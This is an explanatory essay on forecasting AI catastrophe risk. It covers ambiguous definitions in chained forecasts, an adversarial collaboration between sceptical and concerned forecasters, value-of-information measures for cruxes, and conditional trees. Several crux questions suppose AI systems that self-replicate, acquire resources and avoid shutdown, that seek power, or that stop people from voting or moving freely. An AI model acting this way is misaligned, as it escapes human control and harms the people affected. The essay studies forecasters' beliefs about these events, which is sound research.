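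Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have had different harms in mind, and that the scale's thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally bad. They suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than 1 million. In their summary of the scale, "severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" losses begin above $100 billion, so participants had to decide for themselves where to place a loss of $50 billion.

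To see what goes wrong in a chain, call the lower-threshold event L, the higher-threshold event H, and the final outcome X. Suppose X is a permanent collapse of civilisation, which happens only if at least a tenth of humanity dies. Since H is a special case of L:

P(X) = P(L) × P(H | L) × P(X | H)

Suppose a panel puts the chance of permanent collapse at 10 per cent, given that AI has killed a tenth of humanity. Multiplying this by Saeri and colleagues' 21.5 per cent gives 2.15 per cent, while using the tournament experts' 0.35 per cent gives 0.035 per cent, which is 61 times lower. The first calculation leaves out P(H | L), the chance that a catastrophe in the weaker sense becomes one in the stronger sense. In the earlier comparison of one panel with five, a mismatch of a factor of 2.35 at each handover was enough to cancel the advantage of specialists.

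An extra step could connect the two definitions by asking how likely a tenth of humanity is to die, given that AI has killed a million people or caused $100 billion in losses. The answer depends heavily on which of those has happened, so it would be better to ask about them separately. Losses from a wave of fraud, for example, would be weak evidence about the chance of mass death.

Even careful researchers list forecasts of different events together. Hadshar's table of forecasts that AI will kill a tenth of humanity includes 14 per cent from Carlsmith. A footnote explains that this is Carlsmith's probability for the trillion-dollar failure in step 4, which need not kill anyone.

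### Remedies

Decision analysts use a "clarity test" to find vague questions. A question passes if someone who knew everything about the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "AI systems can avoid being switched off" fails because it could mean that they can copy themselves to rented servers or that they can break into secure ones.

A clear question is easier to score, but people may still picture an event it doesn't cover. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey closed, a US government directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. LEAP's question covered restrictions on a model's initial release, so the directive did not count because these models were already out. But if the next panel in a chain were told to assume that a government has restricted an AI release, its members might picture something very like the June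 directive.

Shared scenario documents describe more of the world than one sentence can. LEAP's forecasters clearly took the scenarios into account, since the median expert's risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. But they did not all interpret the scenarios the same way. In the slow scenario, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this scenario close to AGI and objected that the survey offered no slower option. Connacher Murphy, who helped to write LEAP's report, replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He added that the slow scenario also covers slower progress, as the "best matching" option, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse.

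Asking every panel some of the same questions, as Karger and colleagues did, would help researchers find mismatches. If two panels answer the same question differently, they may disagree about the world or may only have read the question differently. Pairs of logically connected questions can help researchers tell which. For instance, anyone who gives extinction through loss of control of AI a higher probability than extinction from AI in general has probably misread a question. AI Impacts could not check for this in 2023 because no respondent saw both questions.

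Someone who sits on two panels can notice, as it arises, a mismatch in how the panels understand a question. The best evidence for this is a single case, an expert who served on two panels in the Swiss earthquake project. But members who sit on more than one panel also carry their own errors from one step to the next.

Finally, a panel can restate the condition in its own words before it answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a similar exercise in which test respondents explained aloud what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey. This gave the researchers some ideas about the gap between tasks and occupations, but the gap remained. However, they were trying to keep their questions comparable from survey to survey, whereas a new chain could change its wording.

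Restating a condition takes effort, so it makes sense to do it as rarely as possible. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical model that needed several thousand conditional probabilities. Its designers grouped the questions that shared a condition, so the specialists did not have to keep imagining a new situation. An AI risk panel could similarly write one paragraph about the world it is assuming and answer all its questions about that world. Members of the previous panel could then check whether the paragraph describes what they forecast.

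## Can groups that disagree about AI risk correct each other?

Two panels can understand a question the same way and still give very different answers. If one is missing a fact or has misunderstood an argument, talking to the other should help. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. After eight weeks, the two groups could explain each other's arguments fairly well, but their median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 100.

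### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The project followed the 2022 tournament, where months of discussion had hardly narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In the tournament they had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasons well. The "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. Since the organisers chose people for their opposed views, the results are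 weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher or superforecaster thinks.

Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, mainly events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

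The main forecast was the chance that by 2100 AI causes an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001 to 2% | 2.4 to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate probably explains little of the change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six cited policymakers' response. No comparison group made forecasts over the same weeks without debating, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news.

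### Did they misunderstand each other?

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. Both said, for example, that killing every human is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that alignment is a difficult technical problem.

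The concerned group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned group's case, although they often argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had the same disagreement about whether to write a chain of steps for catastrophe or for survival. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one person in support of the omitted claim, so the omission may not mean much.

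Rosenberg and colleagues call these results both "moderate" and "strong" evidence against misunderstanding, in different places. "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### Measuring a crux

The groups may instead have had different expectations about the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know what happens by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

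One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Riley, put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent. The crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley gave this a 20 per cent chance and would lower the forecast to 15 per cent if it happened. For these answers to be consistent, Riley's forecast if it does not happen must be (30 − 0.2 × 15) / 0.8, or 33.75 per cent.

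So Riley expects a 20 per cent chance of moving down by 15 percentage points and an 80 per cent chance of moving up by 3.75, which makes the expected change zero. The expected change is zero for any consistent forecaster, since someone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried. A useful measure of a crux therefore has to count how far the forecast moves in either direction.

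Rosenberg and colleagues use a measure called the value of information. If u is the current forecast and x the new one, the size of the move is:

D(x, u) = x ln(x/u) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − u))

D, the size of the move in the forecast, is zero if the forecast stays the same. The value of the crux is the average size of the move, weighted by how likely each answer is. For Riley it is 0.2 × D(0.15, 0.30) + 0.8 × D(0.3375, 0.30), or 0.0148. A perfect crux, which told Riley for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.611, so this crux provides 2.4 per cent of the information Riley could gain.

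That was the median score for the concerned group's best crux resolving by 2030. Participants' individual best cruxes tended to score somewhat higher, providing 5.3 per cent of the possible information for the median concerned participant and 9.5 per cent for the median sceptic.

### How much would the best crux close the gap?

A crux can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer together. To measure whether it reduces disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues use the value of discrimination, which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer.

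The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the most unifying crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair were Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
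|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe with the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a 22.2 per cent chance of the finding. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, so the crux should narrow the gap by about one point. This is a little under 5 per cent of the gap by simple subtraction, and 5.35 per cent on Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic scale.

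Nearly all of that one point comes from Yael. By Yael's numbers, the forecast should not move on average. But under the compromise, the finding is less likely than Yael thinks, so Yael is more likely to end up at the lower forecast. The expected fall is (0.315 − 0.222) × (30.5 − 19.4), or about 1.0 points. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between this pair only if they disagree about how likely it is.

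If evaluators found none of these abilities, Yael would worry less and move closer to Blake's view. If evaluators did find them, the gap between the two would grow to 30 points.

Researchers cannot simply add up the effects of several cruxes, because nobody forecast the risk assuming that two or more of them came true. Some popular topics would have added little anyway. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4 per cent, or if a law required tests of AI systems before deployment.

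One of the less informative cruxes was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent. AI has since solved famous open problems, which probably settles the question, but the participants' own answers imply that this should barely change their forecasts of catastrophe. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12 per cent if AI solved such problems and 0.10 per cent if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20 per cent if it did and about 24 per cent if it didn't.

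### Different cruxes for different groups

The table shows how much of the possible information each crux would give the median person in each group.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
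| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters give over 90% to a technology that could cause extinction existing by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether people could solve alignment. The sceptics wanted evidence that a technology could kill everyone or that AI systems seek power. Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment at 5 per cent. If one were found, the median concerned participant would lower their risk forecast from 25 to 2 per cent, but the median sceptic would not change theirs.

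Each group's most informative near-term crux was whether people similar to them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared, so this doesn't have to be tribal loyalty. But it makes it hard for the groups to correct each other. If the five alignment researchers became less worried, most of the sceptics would ignore it.

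The groups' cruxes did overlap somewhat, however. Rosenberg and colleagues rank cruxes by the raw value of information and find no overlap among the top ones apart from this shared interest in peers. When they are ranked by the share of possible information instead, excluding a question about economic growth by 2070, the evaluation crux comes second for the sceptics and fifth for the concerned group. That makes it a good candidate for a panel drawn from both groups.

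Participants may also have pictured different events. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that, when asked about AI that resists shutdown, someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system resisting powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine something that only technically counts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong also complained that definitions were unclear. This reader thought one of the listed criteria would be much harder to meet than the rest for the largest models, which run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers.

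Some of the conditional forecasts were unstable, too. The concerned group forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median was 37 per cent in the quick version of the question and 17 per cent, below their starting median, in the hour-long version. Many of the rankings could also have changed with a few different participants.

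### Longer horizons

Participants also forecast bad outcomes beyond 2100. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population and AI making people report very low well-being. The table gives the median chance that at least one of these happens.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| The next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

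The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40 per cent, not 30, because medians need not add up.

The two groups look much closer here, but both the range of outcomes and the deadline have changed. For existential catastrophe by 2100, their final forecasts differ by a factor of 167. Widening the range of outcomes while keeping the same deadline cuts this to 4.6, and then extending the deadline to a thousand years cuts it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the narrowing comes from the wider range of outcomes. In percentage points, however, the wider range increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer deadline then reduces it to 10.

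The groups' main disagreement about timing is over when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". The groups were much closer on how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent.

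The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely. Their median estimate of the chance that societies would decide this by 2100 was 20 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

In a matched-panel design, the definition of the capability step affects which group has to address this disagreement. If the step covers only cognitive performance by 2100, it makes almost no difference which group answers it, and the disagreement appears in the next step as one about effects. If the step also requires AI that can run factories and replace people in the last few difficult jobs, much of the same disagreement becomes one about capabilities. The chain's deadline has a similar effect, because a sceptic who expects the danger to come after 2200 will give a low probability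 for 2100 without thinking AI is safe.

### Is it a difference in worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans often drove less intelligent species to extinction. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

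The forecasts of the cruxes give some support to this. There were 37 sets of forecasts, with a few events appearing in both a quick and a longer version. By a new count of the published medians, the concerned group gave the higher probability in 30 of them, the sceptics did in four, and three were tied. The concerned group's higher forecasts extended beyond bad news. They gave an 80 per cent chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems, compared with the sceptics' 10 per cent, and a 12 per cent chance of a collapse in AI investment, compared with the sceptics' 5 per cent.

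These answers look more like a general expectation of change than simple pessimism about AI, since a pessimist would probably have expected fewer safeguards. The tournament's experts also seemed to expect change in general. But the pattern has exceptions, such as a longer question about AI regulation, on which the sceptics' median was 50 per cent and the concerned group's was 36.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned the explanation. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only on AI, that trust doesn't reflect a general worldview and may be special pleading. Another reader thought the group might rely on theory because of the position it holds, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can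 point out that AI has never wiped anyone out.

A third reader replied that this does not make the theory any more likely to be true. The reader added that long arguments about the future usually fail, and that this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a fair reason not to be very confident in the theory, but those records are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast technological change over many decades.

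### Choosing a panel may mean choosing a worldview

The evaluation crux can serve as a chain with two steps. One panel estimates the chance that evaluators find dangerous abilities by 2030, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe with and without that finding. The concerned group's medians were 25 per cent for the finding, 25 per cent for catastrophe with it and 22.8 per cent without it. The sceptics' were 1, 1 and 0.1 per cent. Exchanging the answers gives these totals:

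| Chance of the finding from | Chance of catastrophe from | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Concerned | 23.3% |
| Sceptics | Concerned | 22.8% |
| Concerned | Sceptics | 0.33% |
| Sceptics | Sceptics | 0.11% |

Changing who answers the second step changes the total by a factor of at least 70. An organiser could give that step to alignment researchers because they study how AI systems might pursue dangerous goals, or to superforecasters because they have a good sense of how societies respond to threats. Both choices seem reasonable, but if the alignment researchers came from the concerned group and the superforecasters from the sceptics, the organiser would in effect be choosing the total by choosing the experts.

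The problem is worse if several panels share a worldview, because their errors may be correlated. An organiser could recruit from both camps and have each camp forecast every step, but somebody would still have to decide how to combine the two overall forecasts. With equal weights, the average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 per cent.

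This study also cannot show how much of the difference comes from worldview rather than expertise, because all the concerned participants were subject experts but only two of the sceptics were. A better test would have sceptical specialists and worried superforecasters forecast the same step. The forecasts of Samotsvety's members and some of Carlsmith's reviewers show that both kinds of people exist.

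Even people in the same camp can disagree about how one step affects the next. Participants considered whether a year of more than 15 per cent growth in world output by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely and four saw no effect, with people from both camps on each side. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was near. So a panel of economists could forecast growth perfectly, and the next panel could still disagree about whether it raised or lowered the risk.

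### Letting experts write the steps

Specialists can help with a forecast even if nobody trusts their probabilities, by suggesting which events to watch. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that starts with a forecast, branches on whether some event happens, and ends with a new forecast on each branch.

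The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change the interviewee's forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. They then turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each question to help choose the best, then about 20 minutes on each one that remained.

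The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they were compared with were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with deadlines by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

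The most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and the response would be ineffective. It provided 6.3 per cent of the possible information, while the best of the popular questions provided 0.28 per cent. The most informative question had at first failed the quick filter, which suggests that a minute is too short to judge a crux.

The comparison probably makes the interviews look more effective than they were. The same superforecasters had helped filter the interview questions, while the researchers chose the other questions mainly for their popularity, and people can enjoy forecasting a question that has little bearing on extinction. One very high answer can also greatly raise an average of only eight. Still, the interviews produced cruxes that mattered to people who did not share the experts' worries, which the adversarial collaboration had struggled to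 do.

For example, superforecasters and experts ranked the same question first among those with deadlines by 2030: whether AI systems would stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or going online. If this happened, the superforecasters' average risk estimate would rise from 0.25 to roughly 3 per cent, and the experts' from 17 to roughly 32 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. This measures the combined effect of several cruxes, which the adversarial collaboration could not measure. The number of forecasts doubles with each added question, so ten cruxes would need 1,024 forecasts. As in the adversarial collaboration, the experts who rated the questions were worried about AI and the superforecasters were not, so the researchers could not separate the effect of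 someone's profession from the effect of their views.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites anyone to forecast four of the most informative of these questions and to say how each would change the risk of extinction. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people also take someone else's steps and fill in their own probabilities. If two people still disagree after trying each other's steps, they can see which probabilities account for the difference. If one person's total changes a lot when they use the other's steps, the choice of steps was part of the disagreement.

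### Later exchanges

Later exchanges have tried other ways of getting opponents to engage with each other. Boeree's *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes a conversation that began as an ordinary debate about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Ball, a policy analyst, then had to make the best case for each other's views, attack their own and look for a solution both could accept. This could help people who disagree about the risk agree on a policy, but it does not produce a forecast anyone can score.

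Surveys at public events can also show whether listeners change their minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI risk at Harvard. But they measured the views of an audience, which has less invested in its forecasts than researchers who have spent years defending theirs.

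Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations sometimes change their minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Some said the joint studies had shown when each side's theory held. The AI forecasters had no such data and could only exchange arguments.

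Most of their cruxes will resolve by the end of 2030, and researchers can then check whether participants change their forecasts as they said they would. There is already some reason to doubt that they will. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but a few of them lowered their estimates substantially during the eight weeks because policymakers had started to pay attention.
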